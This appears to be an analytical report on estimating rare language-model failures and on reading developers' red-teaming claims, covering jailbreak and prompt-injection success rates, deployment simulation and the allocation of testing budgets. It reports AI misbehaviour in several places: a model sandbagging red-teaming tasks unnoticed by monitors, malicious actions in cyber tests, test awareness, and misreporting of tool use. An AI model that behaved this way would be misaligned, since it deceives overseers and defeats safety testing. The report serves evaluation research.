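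P(F) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F | last milder event)

Each factor is large enough to measure with a modest sample, even when the product is tiny. The program draws 1,000 random prompts and sets the first threshold so that the most severe 10% of responses pass it. It then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts that produced those responses. It accepts a change only if the new response still passes the threshold, and at a rate that preserves the original odds of each prompt. After 900 new evaluations, it again has 1,000 prompts, all beyond the first threshold, and it sets the next threshold at their top 10%.

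With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the stages were as follows:

| Response length of at least | Share of the current prompts | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| 878 tokens | 10% | 10% |
| 1,719 tokens | 10% | 1% |
| 8,118 tokens | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20,000 tokens | 33.5% | 0.0335% |

The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000, and it took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of random prompts would have produced 1.2 such responses on average, with a 29% chance of producing none. If the prompts at each stage were independent, the standard error of the estimate would be about 17%, compared with 90% for random prompts. The real error is larger because each prompt is a variation on an earlier one.

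The figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" in the paper's abstract applies only to common failures. The program starts with 200 random prompts, and if at least 20 of them cause the failure, it reports the observed share and stops. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, for example, exceeded 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts. When the failure was rarer than one in ten, the method took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

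RareTrap has so far measured only two behaviours, excessive length and repetitive text, and only length on the commercial models. Both have a natural scale, so the program can measure its progress towards a failure. A judge that returns only 0 or 1 provides no intermediate stages. A graded judge might, but only if responses that score slightly worse lead towards harmful ones.

The prompts are also artificial. The program draws 200 random numbers, maps them into the space in which a small language model represents words, and picks the nearest token for each of 40 positions. The procedure doesn't require the tokens to form a sentence. Using a different small model changes the prompts, which can change the estimated probability by up to two orders of magnitude. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B exceeded 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own word representations but on 0.93% of those built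 from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their probabilities as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of what users will see.

They also checked four cases against direct sampling, and the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval in each case. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered.

### Replaying real conversations

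A lab with access to its own traffic can test a new model on real conversations instead of artificial prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. The lab takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. Automated judges count the responses that contain misbehaviour, and the lab uses the count to forecast how often misbehaviour will occur after release. After the release, the same judges count misbehaviour in real traffic, so the lab can check the forecast.

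Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the observed rates. The table gives rates for six of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Observed for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
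| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the GPT-5 releases was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, including how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

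On average, the forecasts scored no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, although they had the lower error for 11 of the 20 behaviours. They helped more with the 11 behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where they had the lower error in eight cases.

Selected inputs predict failure rates poorly, as OpenAI's traditional test, Challenging Prompts, shows. The test consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Of 13 large changes in disallowed content across three releases, the simulation predicted the direction of 12 and Challenging Prompts predicted seven. On extremist content, none of the four models failed on the selected prompts, but the observed rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

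Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to notice that it is in a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 99% of traditional evaluations. Outsiders can get part of this benefit from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data.

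OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding new kinds of misbehaviour takes even more data, because a single odd response is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, the lowest rate they could detect was 0.003%, about seven times the 3/n bound. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen 100 times a day in a system that handles a billion conversations a day.

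### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-6 Astra by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, its coding agent. Another language model simulated the tools so that Astra couldn't damage real systems. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of the runs by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). Accounting only for random variation, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so the improvement on these tasks is probably real.

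Neither model received a flag at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, Astra's rate of such behaviour could still be as high as one in 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor misses nothing.

The system card's account of the simulation gives no rates observed after release, so readers can't check these forecasts as they can those for GPT-5.4. The forecast rates may also be too low, because Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the comparison between the models more than it supports either model's rate. OpenAI also cautions that employees' coding tasks differ from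 what outside customers do.

### Searching and sampling

Tests designed to provoke Astra found serious failures in far fewer runs. The UK AI Security Institute gave it simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in two of 500 runs (0.4%). The institute needed only about 1,000 runs to find a dangerous behaviour and one condition that affects it. But these rates don't estimate how often Astra would do this in deployment, because the institute chose the situations for their difficulty.

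A search needs few target calls because it ignores how common an input is. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 ordinary uses, random sampling takes 100,000 target calls on average to find it, while an attacker that succeeds once in 40 attempts takes 40. The attacker could still take 40 calls if the failure occurred once in ten billion uses. Similarly, Jones and colleagues point out that methods that optimise for a behaviour can find cases too rare ever to matter and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

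A lab can use sampling to put a limit on how often a failure found by a search will occur. The failure's rate is the share of traffic made up of inputs like those the search found, multiplied by their average elicitation probability. The lab can measure the elicitation probability by running the inputs repeatedly, and it can estimate their share of traffic by looking for similar inputs in its logs. Suppose the inputs cause a failure 30% of the time and none appear among 700,000 random conversations. Their share of traffic is then at most 3/700,000, so this kind of failure should occur at most 1.3 times per million conversations. The limit covers only the kind of failure that the search found, and it holds only until users begin to copy the trick.

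## What confidence do developers claim from a limited search?

When developers release a model, they usually make a short public claim about its safety based on a limited search. Most of these claims fall into four kinds, and a reader needs different information about the search to judge each kind.

| Claim | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| No serious failure found | What counts as serious, who searched, for how long and with which attackers, and what lesser failures they found |
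| A success rate at a stated number of attempts | Whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios, how many scenarios there were, and which safeguards were on |
| Better than an earlier or rival model | Whether both models faced the same attacker, budget, scenarios and safeguards, and which models the attacker practised on |
| Low overall risk | All of the above for each test in the argument, how likely each test was to detect a real problem, and which assumptions no test covers |

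Many of the figures below come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. Anthropic gives more detail than its rivals about the number of attempts. In early 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published prompt-injection success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 at one and 200 attempts, with and without safeguards, while OpenAI had published only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 and Google only relative improvements for Gemini 3.

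### No serious failure found

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, Anthropic wrote, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak." Anthropic used the same phrase for Claude Fable 5.1 and, with a hyphen added, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

The claim covers only "critical" jailbreaks, so it is much narrower than "no jailbreak found". Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many offensive tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A critical jailbreak would score high on all four. Outside testers got past Opus 5's safeguards on one task.

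Anthropic describes four searches of Opus 5's safeguards against cyberattacks:

- Anthropic's own automated attacker could make up to 400 calls to the protected model. It learned when the safeguards had blocked it and could go back to an earlier point in the conversation. Its success rate was very low.
- Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one task, with prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work readily on other tasks.
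- 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and completed none. Its automated attacker hasn't completed any either.
- Gray Swan, a company that specialises in red teaming, ran an automated attacker with 150 attempts per task and completed none.

By the 3/n bound, 150 failed attempts on a task are consistent with a success rate of up to roughly 2% per attempt. At that rate, the same attacker would have an even chance of success within another 35 attempts. The bound doesn't strictly hold for attackers that adapt, and the 400 calls by Anthropic's attacker are better counted as a single long search.

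The 16 hours at 10a Labs add little evidence. If experts complete one task per 100 hours on average, as the Trajectory Labs result suggests, 16 hours of work would produce no completed tasks about 85% of the time. One success is a poor basis for an average, but it's enough to show that the shorter search could easily have missed what the longer one found.

Total hours can also be misleading. According to VentureBeat, more than 400 external testers spent over 5,000 hours on the original GPT-5. That averages about 12 hours each. If every tester started from scratch, many may have found the same easy failures, and few may have had time to find one that takes an expert 50 hours.

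Anthropic's definition makes its claim depend less on the length of the search than "no jailbreak found" would. A technique that takes experts hundreds of hours to discover isn't easy to obtain, so it might not count as critical even if a longer search found it. But it becomes easy to obtain as soon as someone publishes it, so the claim can become false after release even if the model doesn't change.

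### A rate at a stated number of attempts

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is the clearest example of how much the number of attempts matters. Anthropic tested it with Shade, Gray Swan's automated red-teaming tool, which combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. In the computer-use test, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface while the attacker planted instructions in what it saw. With extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting), the success rates were as follows:

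| Configuration | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| With safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

In coding tasks, the attack success rate against the same model was 0% after one attempt and after 200. A general claim about prompt injection would have hidden this difference between uses.

The percentages at 200 attempts look more precise than they are. They are consistent with a test of 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic gives for its later test of Opus 5. If so, 78.6% would be 11 scenarios and 57.1% would be eight, and the 95% confidence interval around 78.6% would run from about 50% to 95%.

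For Opus 5, Anthropic changed how it reports the Shade results. Instead of rates at one and 200 attempts, it gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The two can be far apart. If the attacker makes N attempts per scenario and a share r of all attempts succeeds, then the share S of scenarios that break at least once satisfies

r ≤ S ≤ min(1, N · r)

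S is lowest when the attacker succeeds on every attempt in a few scenarios and never in the others, and highest when each success falls in a different scenario.

Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards succeeded at almost the same rate in coding (0.56% of attempts) and computer use (0.54%). The successes in coding, about 45 in 8,000 attempts, were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while those in computer use, about 15 in 2,800 attempts, all came from one of 14 scenarios. A company needs the share of successful attempts to know how many hostile messages will get through, and the number of broken scenarios to know how many of its workflows an attacker could hijack.

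Readers can easily confuse the success rate per attempt with the share of environments broken when a developer reports the rate next to a large number of attempts. In an earlier browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported a success rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Both figures are shares of the attacks that the model encountered. With the safeguards, the share of environments that broke within 100 attempts could have been anywhere from about 1.4% to 100%.

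Even a correctly labelled success rate at one attempt does not reliably predict the rate for longer attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan benchmark in which the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. With a fixed 4.7% chance per attempt, the rates would have been 38% at ten and 99% at 100. To estimate the rate for a longer search, a developer therefore has to measure it or fit a curve such as SABER's.

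A change of attack method can also be mistaken for the effect of more attempts. VentureBeat cites an outside test of GPT-5.2 in which the jailbreak success rate rose from a 4.3% baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios, and presents this as evidence of how defences weaken under sustained attack. But the multi-turn attacks use a different method from the baseline, so the two rates don't show how success changes when the same attack gets more attempts.

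Anthropic's most favourable figures for Opus 5 come from a benchmark of indirect prompt injections, which are placed in material that the agent reads. The attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Comparing that 2.0% with the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 doesn't show how much safer the newer model is, because the benchmark used a fixed collection of attacks, far fewer attempts and different scenarios. On computer use, where both models faced 200 attempts from a Shade attacker, the number of broken scenarios fell from 11 for Opus 4.6 to one for Opus 5, assuming the earlier test also had 14 scenarios. That is a large improvement if the attacker was equally strong both times.

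### Better than an earlier or rival model

Launch announcements often claim that a new model is more robust than an earlier one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it called the model "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions.

A comparison of two models can be reliable even when neither model's own rate means much, since an unrealistic test may be equally unrealistic for both. But both models must be tested under the same conditions, and the origin of the attacks matters as much as their number. OpenAI's evidence for Astra includes regression tests, which check whether jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing still work. A developer has had time to train the new model against those jailbreaks, so progress on them is weak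 evidence of progress against new ones. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attackers, which is better evidence, but its summary of this claim doesn't include a query budget.

In its launch material, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. This comparison also has the problem of using selected prompts. OpenAI's own research, described in the previous section, found that a similar collection of difficult prompts was a poor guide to changes in misbehaviour after release.

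Attacks developed on older models can also make a newer model look more robust than it is. For the coding test of Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacker practised on the test scenarios against a set of earlier models, and Anthropic then used it against the latest ones. Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of the 40 scenarios and Opus 5 in 13. If Opus 4.8 was among the practice models, Opus 5 may have failed less often partly because the attacker had not practised on it.

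The ranking of models also depends on the task. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once, except in the first row, which gives the estimated chance of success within 15 attempts. All models used extended thinking and had no added safeguards.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% | 5.9% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
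| Coding | 200 | 57.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Computer use | 200 | 50.0% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Browser use | 10 | 62.8% | 7.0% | 55.0% | 8.5% |

Opus 5 did best on the benchmark and on computer use, while Sonnet 5 did best on coding and browser use. Calling either one "the most robust model" would therefore require naming the test. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in every row, so these results are good evidence that it is better than Opus 4.8. Differences of a few scenarios, such as 7.0% against 8.5% on browser use (9 scenarios against 11), are too small to rank two models.

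A model can also improve on one safety measure and get worse on another. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in its system card. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users in agent tasks less often than any other model in the comparison.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.05% or 20%?

OpenAI reports that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections work on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeds against Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts on the indirect-injection benchmark. The figures differ by a factor of 400, but both can be correct because the first is a success rate per direct injection and the second is a success rate over up to 15 attempts at indirect injection.

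A small part of the gap comes from how the two rates are counted. The 0.05% is the share of individual injections that succeed, and the 20.0% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. Sol's benchmark figure for a single attempt is 3.1%, so the extra attempts multiply it by about 6.5. The 3.1% is still about 62 times the 0.05%. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, 15 attempts would produce at least one success only 0.75% of the time.

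The type of attack may also differ. Anthropic calls an injection direct when it comes from a malicious user and indirect when it comes from a third party who hijacks the user's intent. If OpenAI uses "direct" in the same sense, the two figures measure different defences. A model may be good at refusing a hostile user and still follow a hostile instruction it finds in a file.

The attackers also differed. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker used for the 0.05% figure. People wrote the benchmark's attacks during a red-teaming competition with 28 scenarios, where they tried to make agents do irreversible harm such as leaking private data or moving money. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models.

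That selection pushes the success rate up, because it discards attacks that work on only one model. But nobody adapted the attacks to Sol, and an attacker who could study its responses might do better. Anthropic also tested Sol through Sol's public service, which may include extra safeguards, but tested its own models without any.

The 0.05% rate is good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red, but weak evidence about prompt injection in general. The 20.0% rate shows that attacks from other people still work. The benchmark is more useful for comparing companies because Opus 5 faced the same attacks. Their success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5 and ten times as high against Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, so it would be more convincing if an independent group repeated it.

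### What if the attacker is weak or unwilling?

A low success rate may come from a strong target or a weak attacker, and more attempts don't necessarily show which. On Anthropic's older computer-use test, which had become too easy, attacks on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had a 0% success rate, even at 200 attempts. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan on a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios on both models.

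The models had looked perfectly safe only because the first attacker was too weak. The results without extended thinking show that a weak attacker can also exaggerate the difference between two models:

| Attacker | Attempts | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.71% | 0.29% |
| Original | 200 | 28.6% | 7.14% |
| Stronger | 1 | 35.4% | 20.0% |
| Stronger | 200 | 85.7% | 85.7% |

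The newer model seemed four times as safe at 200 attempts with the original attacker, but the models were equal with the stronger one. On Opus 4.6, the stronger attacker also achieved more with one attempt than the original did with 200, so the attacker's quality mattered more here than a 200-fold increase in the budget.

This problem recurs as models improve. OpenAI said it built GPT-Red partly because models had saturated common robustness tests. Anthropic has retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Once models score that high, a clean result provides almost no evidence about how they would handle attackers stronger than those in the test.

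One way to check an attacker is to run it on a model with known weaknesses. In the coding test of Opus 4.6, Shade failed in every scenario, but it succeeded in 70% of them on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking. The attacker therefore worked, though a better one might still have succeeded against Opus 4.6. When Anthropic later published coding results for Opus 4.8, the attacker succeeded in 57.5% of scenarios. Either Opus 4.8 was much easier to attack than Opus 4.6 in this setting or the attacker had improved.

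An attacker may also have the ability to find failures but not use it. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported that OpenAI had found Astra underperforming on safety research tasks such as red teaming. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

When a lab uses one language model to test another and finds no failures, the target may be robust, the attacker may lack the skill, or the attacker may not have used the skill it has. Open refusals are the easiest case to notice and fix. Anthropic's cyber attacker, for example, is a "helpful-only" model, a version without the safety training that would make it refuse. Quiet underperformance is harder to detect because the attempts may look genuine. Testing the attacker on a known weakness helps only if it tries as hard on that test as on the real target, so a lab has good reason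 to use attackers from more than one source, including people.

### Low overall risk

Developers also make claims about whole categories of risk. Anthropic assessed the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) as "very low" for Opus 5. By the time it released Opus 5.5 two months later, it called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" and referred to its August risk report for the reasons.

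The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. Among them are that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm without getting caught), that serious and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if a problem did exist. No single search can support the claim about unnoticed misalignment. Anthropic bases it on tests of the models, its experience with earlier models, and an analysis of how it trains them.

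A search can strengthen some of these steps much more than others. Ten times as many test conversations might reveal a rare bad behaviour, but they wouldn't help much if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. It also lists the possibilities that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes and that misalignment appearing only in certain contexts is harder to find than it expects.

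The amount of testing still matters. For its alignment assessment of Opus 5, Anthropic had experts read hundreds of transcripts, generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and automatically screened 15% of the transcripts from reinforcement learning. If the 15% were a random sample, a behaviour that occurred in ten training transcripts would have had an 80% chance of appearing in the sample, and a behaviour that occurred in only one would have had a 15% chance. The screening program would also have to flag the behaviour as a problem, and the chance of that is harder to estimate.

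A claim of low risk is easier to test if the developer says in advance what would overturn it. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk and listed conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold. According to VentureBeat, one condition was a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete suspicious side tasks without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.6 had scored 18%. Another condition was that the number of technical staff with meaningful insight into a model's behaviour fell below 25.

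Such thresholds aren't always available. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's November models, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel whether a model has crossed a line. On biological risk, he asks what higher number would have changed the decision. He still thinks most of these decisions are good, and he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk remains low.

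Outside evaluators can check part of a developer's argument, depending on the scope of their work. In its launch announcement for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says that external evaluators tested the model before release, including METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not assess alignment or compliance with Anthropic's policies, so its testing is not evidence about jailbreaks or hidden aims. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

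In its separate October 2026 review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. But METR based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and less on their alignment training or the safeguards around them. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

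METR agrees that the risk is low, mainly because it thinks the models can't yet do much harm undetected. If that is the main reason, the conclusion gets weaker as models become more capable, even if every new search finds no problems.

### Why do developers rely on other safeguards too?

Anthropic doesn't expect its classifiers, the filters that block harmful exchanges, to be perfectly robust. It searches for weaknesses so that it can repair them. Because it assumes some will remain, it puts several defences around the model, so an attack that gets past one may still fail at another.

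Anthropic's agent products use probes that check incoming material for signs of injected instructions, and some add a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In the browser test, Opus 5 with extended thinking failed in 11 of 129 scenarios without these safeguards and in none with both. By the 3/n bound, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to the attackers in this test.

The failure rates of two layers can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. If each lets through 10% of attacks, together they let through 1% if they are independent, but up to 10% if the same attacks get past both. Anthropic argues that they are independent because one layer examines incoming data and the other outgoing actions. This is plausible, but the only direct way to check it is to search for attacks on the complete system.

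Safeguards also work less well against attackers who can keep trying. On Opus 4.6, they cut the attack success rate in computer use by almost half at one attempt but by only about a quarter at 200. Simple probability would produce a similar pattern. Suppose an attack on one scenario has a 5% chance of success per attempt and a safeguard halves it to 2.5%. The attacker then needs about 27 attempts for an even chance of success, up from about 14, but the chance of success within 200 attempts is above 99% with or without the safeguard.

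The extra attempts help the defender if the operator is monitoring for them. If the operator has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, an attacker gets through 14 attempts unnoticed about half the time, but 27 only a quarter of the time. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack. For chemical and biological misuse, its defences also include a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, and procedures for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. These shorten how long a missed failure remains usable.

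Limits on access reduce the harm a missed failure can cause. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. For Opus 5, Anthropic also tested a setup in which the safety classifiers switch a conversation to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored slightly worse on some measures of alignment, but Anthropic considers the combination safer because the older model is less capable.

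All of these defences can also block legitimate work. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it tries to reduce how many harmless requests its classifiers block. It had made the opposite choice in the browser safeguards for Opus 4.6. The updated safeguards raised false alarms one-fifteenth as often in real traffic, but in tests without extended thinking, the attacker succeeded in about three of 389 scenarios instead of one.

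## How should a lab divide a fixed red-teaming budget?

A lab that can afford one more test has to decide whether to run it, which attacker to use and when to stop. The test is worth its cost only if some possible result would change what the lab does next. After a bad result, the lab might delay the release, add a new safeguard or add examples to the training data. Even a test that finds many failures can't improve the decision if the lab would ship the same model anyway.

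### What is one more test worth?

In decision theory, the value of new information is the expected improvement in a decision from having it. For red teaming, a simple version of this rule is to run the test if

Σ q_k · r_k · L_k > C

where

- q_k is the chance that the test reveals failure k, which the lab doesn't know about yet
- r_k is the chance that the lab then repairs or blocks the failure in time
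- L_k is the harm to expect if the failure stays in the released model, which depends on its severity and on how often it would occur
- C is the cost of the test, including target calls, review and delay

Suppose a quick test has a 90% chance of revealing each of 20 minor failures. Each would do $1,000 of harm, and the lab has a 90% chance of fixing each one it finds. The test is worth about $16,000. A slower test has only a 2% chance of revealing anything, but the failure it might reveal would do $5 million of harm. If the lab has an even chance of fixing that failure in time, the slower test is worth $50,000. If the result arrives so late that the chance of a fix is only 10%, the value drops to $10,000. (All these figures are invented.)

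*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper, also notes that slow evaluation leaves less time for repairs and deliberation. A lab willing to postpone its launch can keep r_k high, so a fixed launch date lowers the value of every late test.

The formula's weak point is that q_k and L_k are guesses about failures nobody has seen. A lab keen to launch can lower its guesses until no further test seems worthwhile. This is harder if the lab writes down its estimates beforehand, along with the results that would change its plans.

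EU law requires the evaluations that regulators demand from AI developers to be proportionate to their purpose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying, because a model that clearly fails a simplified version of a dangerous task is unlikely to manage the real one. In red teaming, however, a cheap attack that works proves that a safeguard can break, but the lab still needs the expensive test if the cheap attack fails, because that failure proves little.

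### When should speed count for more?

Speed matters most when a lab tests many versions of a model, such as the checkpoints (intermediate versions) it saves during training. Testing 50 checkpoints on 500 requests takes up to 500,000 target calls with 20 attempts per request, and up to 5 million with 200. The 20-attempt test can show that a training change has damaged a safeguard while the change is still easy to undo. However, a fast attacker may find the same easy failures every time, so its results can improve from one checkpoint to the next while rarer failures get worse. An occasional long search on a few checkpoints would reveal this.

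A short launch window also favours a fast automated attacker, because finding failures early leaves time to fix them. But real attackers can keep searching after the lab's deadline, and a short search doesn't show that little remains for them to find.

The third case is a service that limits attackers to a few attempts, for example by suspending suspicious accounts. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested budgets of 10 to 100 attempts on four open models and found that such a limit protects strong models much more than weak ones. On OpenAI's gpt-oss models, most of the attacker's gains came between 10 and 50 attempts, while on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, going from 10 to 20 added very little. But these limits apply to each account, and one person can have many accounts. With 50 accounts and 20 attempts on each, an attacker has 1,000 attempts per request. In the earlier worked example, that would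 raise attacker B's success rate from 54% to 96%.

### When should coverage count for more?

Eventual coverage matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't recall them, limit the number of attempts or monitor what people do. Mougan and colleagues list open-source availability and the number of potential users among the early signs that a model may need heavier testing. But anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing, which makes a long search for jailbreaks less useful. The lab might learn more by measuring what the model can do without its safety training. A long search for prompt injections is easier to justify, because the people who run the model usually want it to resist them.

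Coverage also matters when one success is enough to cause the harm. If a single complete answer would help someone make a weapon, L_k is so large that even a small chance of finding the failure can justify an expensive test. No search eliminates the risk, though, and spending the same money on an output filter or tighter access may reduce it more than another 100,000 calls would.

A lab also has reason to search for longer when attackers can make many attempts. It may be unable to match them, since 10,000 attempts on each of 500 requests could take 5 million calls. It can instead forecast the success rate from a smaller test, as SABER does. The lab then has an estimate of how many requests would succeed, but not the working attacks it needs for repairs.

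### One attacker or two?

A lab that can use two attackers in turn faces less of a trade-off between speed and coverage. In the earlier example, attacker A finds many failures early and then few new ones, while B starts slowly but keeps finding more. Out of 500 requests, A succeeds on about 313 with 20 attempts per request, and B on about 269. With 200 attempts per request, A succeeds on about 352 and B on about 442.

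Now suppose A makes up to 20 attempts on each request, and B then makes up to 180 on each request A fails to break. A fails on 187 requests. In 180 attempts, B fails on about 12.4% of the full set. If the two attackers' failures are independent, B also fails on about 12.4% of those 187, or about 23 requests. Together they break about 477 requests, 35 more than B alone.

If the same requests are hard for both A and B, the gain shrinks. In the extreme case, B can break everything that A breaks, so the total is what B would break alone in 180 attempts, or about 438, which is four fewer than it would break with all 200.

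| Attempts per request | Broken, if failures are independent | Broken, if the overlap is complete |
|---|---|---|
| A 20 | 313 | 313 |
| B 20 | 269 | 269 |
| A 10, then B 10 | 360 | 300 |
| A 200 | 352 | 352 |
| B 200 | 442 | 442 |
| A 20, then B 180 | 477 | 438 |

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the general rule for finding faults in software. Applied to red teaming, let a_i be the chance that A fails on request i and b_i the chance that B does. The share of requests that survive both attackers is

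mean(a_i · b_i) = mean(a_i) · mean(b_i) + Cov(a_i, b_i)

The covariance is positive when the same requests are hard for both attackers and negative when each is strong where the other is weak. In the 200-attempt example, the product of the means is 0.046, and B alone would leave 0.116 of the requests unbroken, so using both attackers is better unless the covariance exceeds 0.070. The highest possible covariance is about 0.077, so B alone is better only if almost all the same requests are hard for both attackers.

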